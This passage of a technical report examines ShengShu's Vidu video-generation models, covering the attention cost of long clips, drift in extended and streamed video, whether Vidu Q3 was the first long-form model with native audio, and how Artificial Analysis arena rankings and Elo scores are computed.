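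An older version of the claim is wrong. In a November 2024 release, Shengshu Technology (2024) said that it had introduced U-ViT in 2022 as a world first, but also that it was founded in March 2023. The U-ViT paper lists its authors' institutions as Tsinghua, Renmin University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

ShengShu also says that U-ViT laid an early foundation for modern video models, but its direct influence is harder to establish. Peebles and Xie do not cite it, and *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, credits them with the family of designs that now dominates. *i1*, a text-to-image model whose developers published their full recipe, still uses U-ViT's most distinctive feature, long skip connections. In the tests reported in *i1* (2026), no variant consistently beat U-ViT's original range of skip connections.

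### The cost of a longer pass

A transformer can accept a longer clip, but the cost grows faster than the length. The following numbers are illustrative, because ShengShu hasn't published Q3's settings. They use the same assumptions as the retriever example: 24 frames a second, fourfold compression in time and eightfold in height and width, and two-by-two patches, so that a token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. For 16 seconds at 1080p, the number of tokens is

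$N = \frac{16 \times 24}{4} \times \frac{1920}{16} \times \frac{1088}{16} = 96 \times 120 \times 68 = 783{,}360$

(The height is 1,088 because 1,080 doesn't divide evenly by 16, so the system adds eight rows of padding.) Full attention then has to handle about 614 billion pairs of tokens in each block, at each denoising step. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length:

| Length at 1080p | Tokens | Attention cost, 5 seconds = 1 |
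|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 195,840 | 0.6 |
| 5 seconds | 244,800 | 1 |
| 8 seconds | 391,680 | 2.6 |
| 10 seconds | 489,600 | 4 |
| 16 seconds | 783,360 | 10.2 |
| 60 seconds | 2,937,600 | 144 |

So a 16-second clip is 3.2 times as long as a five-second one and needs about ten times as much attention computation. Two eight-second clips would together need half as much as one 16-second clip.

Attention is not the only expense. A transformer block also processes each token individually, at a cost that grows in step with the length. For a standard block with $d$ numbers per token, the total number of arithmetic operations is roughly

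$24Nd^2 + 4N^2d$

where the second term is attention. If $d$ is 5,120, a plausible width for a large video model, attention takes about eight times as much work as everything else in the five-second clip and about 25 times as much in the 16-second clip. The whole calculation then costs 9.5 times as much for the longer clip, so the tenfold estimate is close.

Sound adds little to the token count. At the 25 audio tokens per second assumed earlier, 16 seconds of sound add 400 tokens to the video's 783,360. Adding sound to a long clip is hard for other reasons, such as finding training videos with clean speech and getting the timing right.

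Using patches of four by four positions would reduce computation by cutting the number of tokens to a quarter, but it would also lower the quality. Bao and colleagues needed small patches for good images in their U-ViT tests, and Peebles and Xie found that smaller patches improved DiT at every model size. Developers can also reduce computation by making attention skip most pairs of tokens.

Another option is to generate the video at a lower resolution and enlarge it afterwards. At 540p, a 16-second clip has a quarter as many tokens as at 1080p and needs a sixteenth of the attention computation. The version of Vidu released to the public in 2024 came with an upscaler that brought its clips to 1080p, according to KrASIA. ShengShu describes Q3's 1080p as "native", which would mean that Q3 doesn't upscale, but a buyer can't verify that from the finished file.

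Cost is probably the main reason the public versions stopped at four to ten seconds for so long, though ShengShu hasn't given a reason. Long clips may also have failed too often to sell.

### Drift

Extending a clip takes less compute than generating a longer one in a single pass, but it gives the model less information to work from. Suppose the golden retriever from the earlier example runs behind a tree just as the clip ends. If the extension starts from the last frames, which show only the tree, the dog may come out with a different coat. In a single pass, the model can use the tokens from before the dog disappeared when it generates the dog's return.

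Even if the dog stays in view, small errors build up. The model might make the fur slightly too smooth in one extension, and the next extension starts from that fur and smooths it a little more. After enough extensions, the dog has lost its markings and the meadow may have changed colour. This slow loss of identity and detail is called drift. Extending a ten-second clip to one minute in seven-second steps would take eight extensions.

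Part of the problem is that a model trained to continue real videos always starts from perfect frames during training. In use, it has to continue its own frames, which contain kinds of errors that weren't in its training data.

A film joined from separate clips has less of this problem, because each shot can start afresh from the same reference pictures. But it has cuts where the clips meet, and characters can still change between shots. On its product page, Vidu promises "less stitching, fewer broken beats" with Q3's 16-second clips. The saving is modest, since a one-minute film needs at least four Q3 clips, compared with six at Q2's ten-second limit.

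### Vidu S1 and S2: video without a fixed end

ShengShu has since built a separate line of models that generate a continuous stream. *Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that animates a picture of a person, pet or cartoon character while the user gives it spoken instructions. It produces 540p video at up to 42 frames a second on several of Nvidia's consumer RTX 5090 graphics cards. That is faster than playback, so the stream can keep going.

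S1 uses autoregressive diffusion. It generates a short piece of video and sound by removing noise, then uses that piece as part of the starting point for the next. At any moment the model works with three things:

- A fixed reference, made from the user's picture and the first piece that the model generated. It stays for the whole stream and keeps the character's face from wandering.
- The most recent pieces, which drop out one by one as the stream moves on.
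- The new piece, which starts as noise.

Because this window has a fixed size, each new piece takes the same amount of computation however long the stream has been running. Attention computation over a whole clip of length $L$ grows with $L^2$, while attention computation within a window of length $W$ grows with $L \times W$. With a four-second window, a one-minute stream would need a fifteenth of the attention computation of a one-minute clip made in one pass.

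The window makes an endless stream computationally practical but doesn't by itself stop drift. S1 uses several methods to limit it. In training, the model sometimes continues real video and sometimes video with added noise, so it learns to continue from imperfect footage. When generating video, it keeps two copies of each recent piece, one still noisy and one clean. The noisy copy guides the early denoising steps, because its noise hides fine detail, including small errors, but leaves the broad movement visible. The model uses the clean copy only at the last step, when it fills in the detail.

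Zhang and colleagues say that S1 streams indefinitely "without blurring, drift, or visual distortion". Two months later, many of the same researchers were still working on the problem. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vidu S2*, write that errors pass from segment to segment in a stream and eventually cause "drift or collapse", and they introduce a new training method against it, Self-Replay Forcing:

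1. The model generates a long stream from its own earlier output, as it would for a user.
2. The researchers add noise to every segment of that stream.
3. The model goes through the noisy stream again, and they train it on the result. A mistake in a late segment can now change how the model handles the earlier segments that led to it.

S2 also raised the resolution to 720p, at 25 to 42 frames a second. The main model still works at a lower resolution, and a second, smaller network enlarges each piece in a single step. Users can introduce a new object, garment or background mid-stream. The character can also dance, which was difficult for S1. A companion model, S2-Editing, changes the style, clothes, character or background of a live video as it comes in.

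### What a stream gives up

The most basic thing a model loses by streaming is the ability to use later moments when generating earlier ones. In a single pass, if a woman is going to drop a cup in the tenth second, her grip can begin to loosen in the eighth. A streaming model has to show the eighth second before it generates the tenth, when the user may not yet have asked for the cup to fall, and it can't change what the viewer has already seen.

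The model also loses access to each piece of video once it leaves the window, apart from the fixed reference. S2 partly compensates with a second AI model that monitors the stream and writes the prompts. If the user asks the character to pick up a cup and then smile, the prompt for the smile also includes the fact that the character is still holding the cup. This keeps facts that the prompt puts into words, but it doesn't preserve what a room looked like three minutes ago.

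S1 and S2 cover a much narrower range of scenes than ordinary clips do. For S1, Zhang and colleagues trained on clips of 3 to 60 seconds, each with one subject and no cuts, and kept only those with a still or slow-moving camera to reduce drift. S2's training videos include dances filmed with a moving camera, but the researchers stabilised the backgrounds first. This training leaves out the cuts and scene changes that the first Vidu could make in 16 seconds. Q3 is therefore better suited to a short drama, even though its clips are limited in length.

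To generate video faster, S1 takes three denoising steps for each piece, where an ordinary diffusion model may take 50. Zhang and colleagues found that the main method for reducing the steps, used alone, often made the output unstable, with a drifting camera and degraded content, so they had to add a second training objective to control this.

Some evidence suggests that S2's streams stay consistent for minutes. On StreamAV-Bench, a public test with streams of up to 180 seconds, S2 scored 0.998 out of 1 for subject consistency and 0.993 for background consistency. Its closest competitor, Live Avatar, scored 0.997 and 0.989, so S2's lead is tiny. High scores are also easy to get with a single character in front of a still background.

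The human ratings cover even less time. Evaluators rated S2 above several commercial rivals at every length from 10 to 90 seconds. In separate side-by-side comparisons, they preferred it overall to a Runway model 85.7% of the time. That is six out of seven, and the other percentages in the comparison are also multiples of one seventh, so each may be based on as few as seven judgements. "Infinite length" accurately describes the design of S1 and S2, since nothing in it forces a stream to stop, but neither set of results shows whether a character still looks the same after an hour.

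## Was Vidu Q3 the first of its kind?

Vidu Q3 was not the first of its kind, at least as ShengShu worded the claim. On 5 January 2026, the Israeli software company Lightricks released LTX-2, a model that generates video and sound together in clips of up to 20 seconds. Q3, which is limited to 16 seconds, reached customers about three weeks later. It may still have been first in a narrower sense, but Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 limit how broad that claim can be.

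ShengShu Technology made the claim twice in the January release. Q3 is first the industry's first long-form model to deliver sound and picture "in a single output", and later the first to support up to 16 seconds of them "in a single pass". The second wording is stricter, because a single output can still come from two separate models. As an argument, the claim looks like this:

1. Q3 generates sound and picture together in a single pass.
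2. A 16-second clip is long-form.
3. No earlier model generated long-form clips in this way.
4. Therefore, Q3 was the first long-form model with native audio.

The first premise relies on ShengShu's own claim, which we can accept for the sake of argument. The second depends on definitions. Vidu itself recommends Q3 for "short-form series", so even some of the finished works the model is meant for are short.

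Neither 16-second clips nor native audio was new. The first Vidu made silent 16-second clips in 2024, and several models had native audio by the end of 2025. ShengShu's claim therefore depends on a minimum length for "long-form" that Q3 meets and all earlier models with native audio miss. If LTX-2 counts, no such minimum exists, because its 20-second clips are longer than Q3's 16-second ones.

Lowering the threshold for "long-form" only adds competitors. Lightricks was already advertising "long-form capability" for LTX-2 in October 2025, when its clips with sound could last up to 10 seconds.

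### The models before Q3

Some well-known models with native audio probably made clips too short to matter here. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski et al., 2026) gives limits of 12 seconds for Google's Veo 3 and 10 for Alibaba's Wan 2.5. These are a competitor's figures and may be wrong. The same passage gives 16 seconds for Sora 2, which matches none of the limits OpenAI set before Q3 came out. Google began to roll out Veo 3.1 in mid-October 2025, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI and Google Unveil Updates to Video Models Sora and Veo*. ByteDance followed in December with a model for "native, joint audio-video generation", described in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025).

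The closest competitors were these:

| Model | Available from | Longest clip with sound | Resolution | Made in a single pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, for programmers | 6 October 2025 | 12 seconds | Up to 1,792 × 1,024 | Probably |
| Sora 2, app and website | 16 October 2025 (longer clips) | 15 seconds, or 25 for Pro subscribers | 720p for Plus subscribers | Probably at 15 seconds, unclear at 25 |
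| LTX-2, first launch | October 2025 | 10 seconds | Up to 4K advertised | Yes, according to Lightricks |
| Wan 2.6 | 16 December 2025 | 15 seconds | 720p or 1080p | Probably |
| LTX-2, open release | 5 January 2026 | 20 seconds | Up to 4K advertised | Yes at low resolution |
| Vidu Q3 | 27 January 2026 | 16 seconds | Up to 1080p | Yes, according to ShengShu |

### LTX-2

The licence for LTX-2 gives its release date as 5 January 2026. Lightricks published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it straight away. The company also sold access through its own website and resellers such as Fal and Replicate, according to GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*. Both GamesBeat and NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* give the 20-second limit.

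LTX-2 is a better-documented case of native audio than Q3. Its video stream has 14 billion parameters and its audio stream has 5 billion, and Jung and colleagues' experiment showed that the connection between them has a real effect. Like ShengShu, HaCohen and colleagues use the term "long-form", calling LTX-2 "uniquely suited for long-form creative content".

ShengShu's best reply is about how LTX-2 reaches 1080p, which takes three stages:

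1. The model generates the whole clip at about half a megapixel, roughly a quarter of the pixels in 1080p. This stage settles the composition, the movement and the basic timing of sound and picture.
2. A separate network enlarges the video latent.
3. The system cuts the enlarged latent into overlapping tiles, in space and in time. The main model refines each tile independently, and the system blends them together before decoding.

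HaCohen and colleagues chose this method to avoid the memory needed to process a high-resolution latent in a single pass. LTX-2 joins separately refined pieces at 1080p, so on a strict definition its clips come from a single pass at the base resolution but not at 1080p.

The difference affects how much computation is needed. If two models compressed video equally, a 20-second clip at half a megapixel would need about a tenth of the attention computation of a 16-second clip at 1080p. If Q3 generates 16 seconds at 1080p directly, its task is considerably harder than that of LTX-2's first stage.

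But it isn't known whether Q3 does, and ShengShu's description of its 1080p as "native" doesn't settle this. Lightricks also calls LTX-2's 4K "native", for example in Johnson's *Introducing LTX-2*, even though the model's 1080p starts from a much smaller picture. In this industry, "native" may only mean that the system outputs the finished file at that size. ShengShu's claim to have been first also doesn't mention resolution, and Q3 offers 540p, which is about the size of LTX-2's base clip.

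NVIDIA's guide lists 4K, 50 frames per second and 20 seconds together for LTX-2, but users may not have been able to combine them. For the faster version of the later LTX-2.5, LTX allows 20-second clips only at 720p or 1080p and 24 or 25 frames per second, and limits 4K clips to 10 seconds. If LTX-2 had the same limits, its 20-second clips would still match Q3's resolution and frame rate.

There is also little evidence about the quality of LTX-2's longest clips. HaCohen and colleagues measured its speed on 121 frames, about five seconds of video, and warn that the picture can drift and the sound can lose synchrony beyond roughly 20 seconds. Poor quality at 20 seconds would be a reason to prefer Q3, but it would not support ShengShu's claim that Q3 was first.

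### Sora 2

Sora 2 is harder to compare because its limit on clip length varied by subscription and platform. OpenAI launched the model on 30 September 2025 with "synchronized dialogue and sound effects" (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Clips were initially limited to 10 seconds. On 16 October, OpenAI raised the limit to 15 seconds for all users and to 25 seconds for Pro subscribers on the website (eWeek, *Sora 2 Update*; Çelebi, *OpenAI's Sora 2 now makes 25-second videos*, 2025).

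The API, the interface through which other software uses a model, offered programmers shorter clips of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. In *Sora-2-pro longer videos not working?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the API rejected requests for 15 and 25 seconds and that some clips stopped mid-sentence. OpenAI added longer clips to the API, and 1080p for the Pro model, on 12 March 2026, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* then listed lengths of 16 and 20 seconds.

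Pro subscribers could make Sora clips well over 16 seconds long more than three months before Q3's release, but software companies that bought access through the API couldn't until six weeks after it.

It isn't clear whether the 25-second clips came from a single pass. OpenAI announced them together with storyboards, which let Pro subscribers merge several scenes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave Sora 2 two big upgrades*. If every 25-second clip was a set of merged scenes, none of them would count against ShengShu's claim to be first. However, OpenAI's post, which ForkLog reproduces, lists storyboards and longer clips as separate updates without linking them.

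The later API guide supports the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI distinguishes a generation of up to 20 seconds from an extension, which returns a "stitched result", so Sora 2 could probably make 20 seconds in one run by March. This is weaker evidence about October because, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved API customers to a newer version of the model in January.

Outsiders can no longer test Sora. On 24 March 2026, 12 days after lengthening the API's clips, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI said that the research team would continue to work on simulating the world, with the aim of improving robots. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on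 26 April and the API on 24 September.

### Wan 2.6

Alibaba's Wan 2.6 came out six weeks before Q3, with a maximum clip length one second shorter. In its launch note of 16 December 2025, Alibaba promised clips of up to 15 seconds and better synchronisation of sound and picture, according to AI Video Maker (2026), a service that offers the model. Runware's *Wan2.6*, a reseller's page, describes the sound as native and lists 15-second clips at 1080p. The page is undated, so Alibaba may have added that combination after the launch.

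ShengShu can exclude Wan 2.6 by defining "long-form" as at least 16 seconds, but it's hard to see a reason for that threshold other than that Q3 meets it. Sixteen seconds is 7% longer than Wan 2.6's 15 and needs about 14% more attention computation, which is a modest increase. The extra second doesn't make a new kind of story possible either, since Alibaba (2025) was already advertising Wan 2.6's "extended duration for richer narratives".

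### What is left of "first"

ShengShu could defend the claim by adding conditions to it. Each of them removes some competitors:

| Added condition | Sora 2 | Wan 2.6 | LTX-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 seconds | Only the 25-second clips still count | Excluded | Still counts |
| Strictly a single pass | Uncertain at 25 seconds | Probably still counts | Counts at low resolution only |
| 1080p | Probably excluded | Still counts | Still counts |
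| Access through an API | Excluded above 12 seconds | Probably still counts | Still counts |

API access is the most natural of these conditions for a company that sells to businesses. It gives ShengShu a lead over OpenAI but not over LTX-2, which businesses could buy through an API or download and run themselves.

No single condition excludes all three. ShengShu has to require both a strict single pass and 1080p to exclude LTX-2, and it also has to set the threshold at 16 seconds to exclude Wan 2.6. The claim then is that Q3 was the first model to generate 16 seconds of sound and 1080p video in a single pass, without enlarging the picture or refining it in tiles. This may well be true, and it would be a respectable engineering result, but nobody else can confirm it until ShengShu explains how Q3 produces 1080p.

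The current evidence supports, at most, the claim that Q3 was among the first publicly available models to generate 16 seconds of video with native audio, and probably the first from a Chinese company. The claim about Chinese companies is less certain. Story321's *Alibaba Launches Wan 2.6* describes 15 seconds as the longest single generation in China in mid-December, but it's a weak source, and another Chinese company could have passed 15 seconds in the six weeks before Q3's release.

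Lightricks made a careless claim about clip length too. HaCohen and colleagues wrote in January that LTX-2's 20 seconds exceeded the limits of existing alternatives, but Sora's Pro subscribers had been making 25-second clips since October.

### A different "first" in February

Six days after the January release, ShengShu announced a funding round of more than 600 million yuan. In that announcement, ShengShu Technology (2026) called Q3 "the world's first video model built for storytelling", dropping the word "long-form". The company still listed the 16 seconds of synchronised sound and picture as a feature, but no longer claimed them as a first.

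ShengShu didn't explain the change, and it may just have wanted a better slogan for investors. The new claim is harder to disprove, because "built for" describes what the developers intended rather than what the model can do. But it's no more convincing, because Alibaba had introduced Wan 2.6 with "flexible multi-shot storytelling" in December, and Johnson had promised "cohesive storytelling" from LTX-2 two months before that.

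## What "No.1 in China and No.2 globally" measured

The ranking in the January release very probably covered silent clips, in which case it didn't measure Q3's native audio. But it came from a blind test that ShengShu didn't run, which makes it better evidence than most of the release. When Artificial Analysis later had people compare clips with the sound on, Q3 scored fourth among the models released by January, and first among the Chinese ones.

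ShengShu Technology (2026) attributed both positions to the latest Artificial Analysis rankings, but didn't say which one. By spring, Artificial Analysis had at least four, covering clips made from text or from an image, each with or without sound.

### How the arena works

George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith built Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023 and launched it publicly in January 2024, according to Podverse. They run their own tests because AI companies prompt their models in different ways and pick flattering examples.

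For images and video, the firm uses an arena, a test in which people see two models' outputs for one prompt, without the models' names, and choose the better. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes its first one, where the general public judged still pictures. The video arena now works like this, according to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*:

1. Two models each make a clip from the same prompt. The clips last 10 seconds, at 1080p and 24 frames per second, or as close to that as the model allows.
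2. An evaluator watches both clips in one player and can switch between them. Each has to play for at least eight seconds before the evaluator can vote.
3. On the boards with sound, evaluators use headphones and judge the sound as well. The firm evens out the loudness, so a clip can't win by being louder.
4. The evaluator picks the clip they prefer.

Suppose the prompt describes a woman dropping her mother's cup. One clip might have the more convincing face and the other the better crash, but the evaluator has only one vote. Short hints beside the clips point out what the prompt is meant to test.

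The firm uses a private group of evaluators it has screened. About one comparison in five is a check with a widely agreed answer, and the firm discards all votes from any session that fails these checks.

The January votes may have come from a wider group. At about that time, visitors to a public Artificial Analysis page could vote for the left or right video, and the firm's *Vidu Q2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* attributed the scores to arena users. By late October, the firm counted public votes only on the silent boards, and only those cast before 1 January 2026. Q3 came out after that date, so its recent scores depend entirely on the private evaluators.

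### From votes to Elo scores

To turn thousands of separate choices into a ranking, Artificial Analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model, as does Rapidata, another company that ranks video models by votes. It gives each video model a strength, $p$, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$

A computer then looks for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes together most likely. The Elo score, which comes from chess, expresses the same strength on a more convenient scale:

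$R = 400 \log_{10} p + \text{constant}$

If the gap is the opponent's score minus the model's own, the model's expected share of wins is

$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\text{gap}/400}}$

| Points behind | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |

For example, if people prefer A to B in 640 of 1,000 comparisons, those votes on their own put A 100 points ahead. If B beats C by the same margin, A should be 200 points ahead of C and win 76% of their comparisons. If A actually wins only 70%, no set of scores fits all the results perfectly, so the computer calculates the scores that fit best overall.

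A model's score therefore depends on the strength of its opponents as well as on how often it wins. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which presents an academic arena with over 6,000 votes, reports that Elo generally works well but that an uneven mix of easy and hard pairings can bias it.

The constant in the formula is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the gaps and predictions unchanged, so the firm has to fix one reference model's score at 1,000.

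Each score also has a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance in the votes might have moved it. In June, Q3 Pro scored 1,079, plus or minus 9, on the text-to-video board with sound. That margin is about what one would expect from its 6,396 samples. With that many votes, chance can shift a win rate near 50% by about 1.2 percentage points, or eight or nine Elo points.

The rank range expresses this uncertainty as leaderboard positions. Q3's range in June was 7 to 13, because six models would have ranked above it at the top of its interval (1,088 points) and twelve at the bottom (1,070). Artificial Analysis has since switched to simulating the whole leaderboard, because the other models' scores are uncertain too. It also warns that the intervals may be slightly too narrow, since they treat every vote as independent even when several come from the same person or concern the same prompt.

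### Which ranking ShengShu meant

The Chinese business site 36Kr reported that Q3 came second, behind xAI's Grok model and ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. Atlas Cloud, which resells Q3, also puts it second, but behind Sora 2.

36Kr's version is more likely to be right. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a matching order from when Grok Imagine 1.0 came out, also in January. Grok was first for both text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis.) Atlas Cloud's table gives Sora 2's score only as "~1250+" and its release date as "Pre-2026", so the table probably wasn't copied from the leaderboard.

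The competing models and the scores both suggest that people were judging silent clips. The DeepLearning.AI article lists Kling 2.5 Turbo's price as "without audio", and VABench, the comparison of joint and separate models described earlier, also used it as a silent model. Runway Gen-4.5 was not on the leaderboard for video with sound in June.

Atlas Cloud gives Q3 a score of 1,220 to 1,244, which may be a confidence interval. In about May, Reka's *Where models stand*, which copies results from several leaderboards, listed Q3 Pro at 1,221 for text-to-video. Reka's scores are clearly from the leaderboard for video without sound. For example, it listed Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,248, close to that model's June score of 1,250 without sound and far from its 1,093 with sound. Q3 scored 1,079 with sound.

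It isn't clear when Artificial Analysis opened its leaderboards for video with sound. They existed by about April, when *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported the leaders of all four categories. Their original reference model seems to have been Seedance 1.5 pro, which came out in December 2025, so they probably opened between those dates. If they opened after 30 January, the ranking in the release must have been for silent clips.

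Second place was also close to a tie. On the silent board, Grok had 1,233 points in June, 12 more than Q3 had around May. A 12-point gap means Q3 would win 48% of comparisons with Grok, so voters found its picture about as good.

### Where Q3 would have ranked with sound

Later scores give an idea of how Q3 would have done in January if people had judged the videos with sound. The table omits models released after January. The June scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the August scores are from its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

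| Model | From text, June | From an image, August |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | 1,085 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,089 | 1,073 |
| Sora 2 (December version) | 1,080 | Not listed |
| **Vidu Q3 Pro** | **1,079** | **1,060** |
| Grok Imagine | 1,078 | 1,076 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 | Not listed |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,029 | 893 |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 982 | 1,004 |
| LTX-2 Fast | 929 | 930 |
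| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | 872 |

Q3 is fourth in both columns. From text, it was practically level with Sora 2 and Grok, and its 10-point gap to Veo 3.1 Fast was also within the margin of error. "No.2 globally" would have been a slight exaggeration for clips with sound, although in each column only Google and one other company had a higher-ranked model.

The "No.1 in China" claim is well supported. Q3 led the next Chinese model by 50 points in text-to-video and 56 points in image-to-video, so it would win about 57% and 58% of head-to-head comparisons, respectively.

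LTX-2 did much worse, although it offered long clips with sound before Q3 did. Q3 would win about 70% of comparisons with LTX-2 Fast and a larger share against LTX-2 Pro.

This reconstruction is approximate because people cast the votes months later, some of them in comparisons with newer models, and developers may have updated their models in the meantime. For instance, the board dates Veo 3.1 to January 2026, although Google began releasing it the previous October.

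Arena, a rival platform formerly called LM Arena, had a different order. On 27 January, the day Q3 reached customers, its text-to-video ranking had models from Google and OpenAI in the top three places and one from xAI in fourth (Arena, 2026). The best Chinese model, from Alibaba, was eighth. The rank ranges of the first seven models overlapped, so the difference between the two platforms may be smaller than it looks.

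Arena also puts clips with and without sound on the same board, and sound can affect a model's rank. On its December board, Veo 3 is 22nd with audio and 26th without, while Veo 3 Fast is 19th with audio and 27th without.

### Q3's position since January

Q3 soon lost second place. Magic Hour (2026), another site that collects scores, no longer had it among Artificial Analysis' top five for text-to-video on 6 April. Later positions on the firm's boards were these:

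| Date | Board | Position of Q3 Pro | Score | Leader's score | Expected wins against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May | Text-to-video, silent | 7th | 1,221 | 1,368 | 30% |
| June | Text-to-video, with sound | 10th (range 7–13) | 1,079 | 1,211 | 32% |
| August | Image-to-video, with sound | 17th (range 17–18) | 1,060 | 1,192 | 32% |
| Late October | Image-to-video, with sound | 16th (range 13–17) | 1,016 | 1,140 | 33% |

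The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and they also include the faster Q3 Turbo, which was 20th with 967 points.

The falling scores are not evidence of a decline, because each board has its own pool of votes and the firm changed the reference model from Seedance 1.5 pro to Kling 3.0 Pro between August and October. Kling 3.0 Pro, for example, had 1,250 points on the silent text-to-video board in June, 1,093 on the one with sound, 1,071 on the image-to-video board in August and exactly 1,000 in October. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's leaderboards, also warns against comparing scores across boards.

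The share of wins is easier to interpret because it depends only on the gap between two models on the same board. In every row, viewers would prefer Q3's clip to the leader's in about a third of comparisons.

Most of the fall in rank came from new competitors. Nine models were above Q3 in June, and six of them had come out after January. Four of those six were versions of Kling 3.0, which the board lists separately by type and resolution. If the board counted only each company's best model, Q3 would have been sixth instead of tenth.

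The rise from 17th to 16th in the autumn doesn't mean that Q3 improved either. Several strong newcomers had joined the board, but Artificial Analysis had removed models that were above Q3 in August, including SkyReels V4, Wan 2.7 and the original Grok Imagine. It had also reduced Q3's sample count from 15,203 to 4,953, perhaps because it now left out public votes or comparisons with the removed models.

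These changes reversed some close results. Q3 was 11 points behind Kling 3.0 Pro in August and 16 points ahead in October.

Vidu Q4 Preview wasn't on the October board, although ifanr had tried it on 8 October. On 1 December, no Vidu model was in the top 15 of the text-to-video board at Arena (2026), which covered 51 models and 983,988 votes. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was first. In November, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* tested Q4 Preview against Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, which ranked fourth, sixth and eighth on the December Arena board.

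This doesn't necessarily mean Q4 Preview did badly. IT之家 points out that a new model needs a certain number of votes before Arena lists it. Arena may also not have tested Q4 Preview at all.

### How much a rank is worth

A blind vote is still one of the better ways to compare video models. Voters don't know which company made a clip, so the company's reputation can't influence them, and the developer doesn't choose the prompts. Artificial Analysis also fixes the seed where a model allows it, and says it takes no money for listings or favourable results.

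It also measures which clips people prefer. The VA-Judger study found that automatic measures are poor at predicting this. NVIDIA's *Arena*, the documentation for a similar voting tool, recommends this kind of test for subjective questions, such as which generated video looks more plausible.

The alternative is often a comparison by the seller. On its website, Vidu compares Q3 with Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 on voice and sound, facial emotion, and anime, which it chose because it considers emotion and expressive storytelling to be Q3's strengths. It publishes the prompts, so others can repeat the tests. But in the arena in June, with a much broader set of prompts, Q3 would have won only 32% of comparisons with Seedance 2.0 and 48% with Kling 3.0 Pro.

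The firm writes the arena's prompts to separate the best models and drops prompts that no longer do so. This makes the ranking more precise, but it probably makes the differences between models look larger than they would to a customer with an ordinary request, such as a golden retriever in a meadow.

Artificial Analysis has 1,000 prompts for text-to-video with sound, spread evenly over ten uses and ten abilities. Only two of the abilities, sound synchronisation and dialogue with lip-sync, are directly about sound. A model could therefore rank well overall despite poor lip-sync, which would be a serious flaw in a short drama. Artificial Analysis publishes a leaderboard for each ability once it has enough votes, and the one for dialogue would be more useful to ShengShu's customers than the overall rank.

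The arena clips are also too short to test what ShengShu calls long-form. They last 10 seconds, while Q3 can generate 16, so the ranking doesn't measure whether a model stays consistent after the first 10 seconds.

People who watch a clip once or twice may also favour polish, such as rich light and smooth camera movement, over accuracy, which is harder to notice. DoNews reports that creators complain about a lead character's face changing between shots, products that don't match the reference photo, and garbled Chinese characters on signs. It also counted failed attempts and retries in the cost of a usable video. A vote between two finished clips doesn't measure most of this.

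Developers may also learn what does well in a particular arena. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions research suggesting that Arena leaderboard positions partly reflect adaptation to the platform. There is no evidence that ShengShu did this, and a private group of evaluators and regularly changed prompts should make it harder.

A more obvious problem is that companies choose when to announce a rank. Artificial Analysis recalculates its scores every hour, and a new model starts with few votes and a wide margin of error, so it can rank higher at first than it will later. The company can issue a press release while the rank is high and has no reason to issue another when the model drops to seventh. Kling AI announced first place for Kling 2.5 Turbo, which was behind both Grok and Runway by the time Grok Imagine came out.

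PixVerse, another Chinese company, announced that its V5.6 model ranked second in the world for both text-to-video and image-to-video. The company also said the blind tests covered cost-efficiency, but voters only choose the clip they prefer. V5.6 came out within weeks of Q3, and both companies' claims to second place could have been true on different days or different leaderboards. In June, V5.6 ranked 20th for video with sound and would have won about a third of its comparisons with Q3.

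## Reference-to-video: guiding a clip with images and videos

In reference-to-video, the user supplies images or videos that fix a character, object, place, movement or style. The rankings above don't cover it, because they compare only clips made from text or from one starting image. In January, ShengShu called Vidu Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro the first video model in the world "where anything can serve as a reference". "Anything" is an exaggeration, since ShengShu lists only images and videos as references. So is "first", since Kling O1, a rival model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came out in 2025 and also combines the two.

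Suppose a studio is making a short drama about a baker and has a photograph of her. It could use the photograph in several ways:

- Animating a first frame: the photograph becomes the start of the clip, and the model generates what follows. The clip has to begin with that pose, background and light.
- Filling in between two frames: the studio supplies a first and a last frame, and the model generates the movement between them. Vidu Q2 has this mode too, as Zhang reported in October 2025.
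- Fine-tuning: the studio trains the model further on several photographs of the baker, until the model connects her face with a new word.
- Reference-to-video: the photograph never appears as a frame. The model takes the baker's face and clothes from it, and the prompt determines where she is and what she does.

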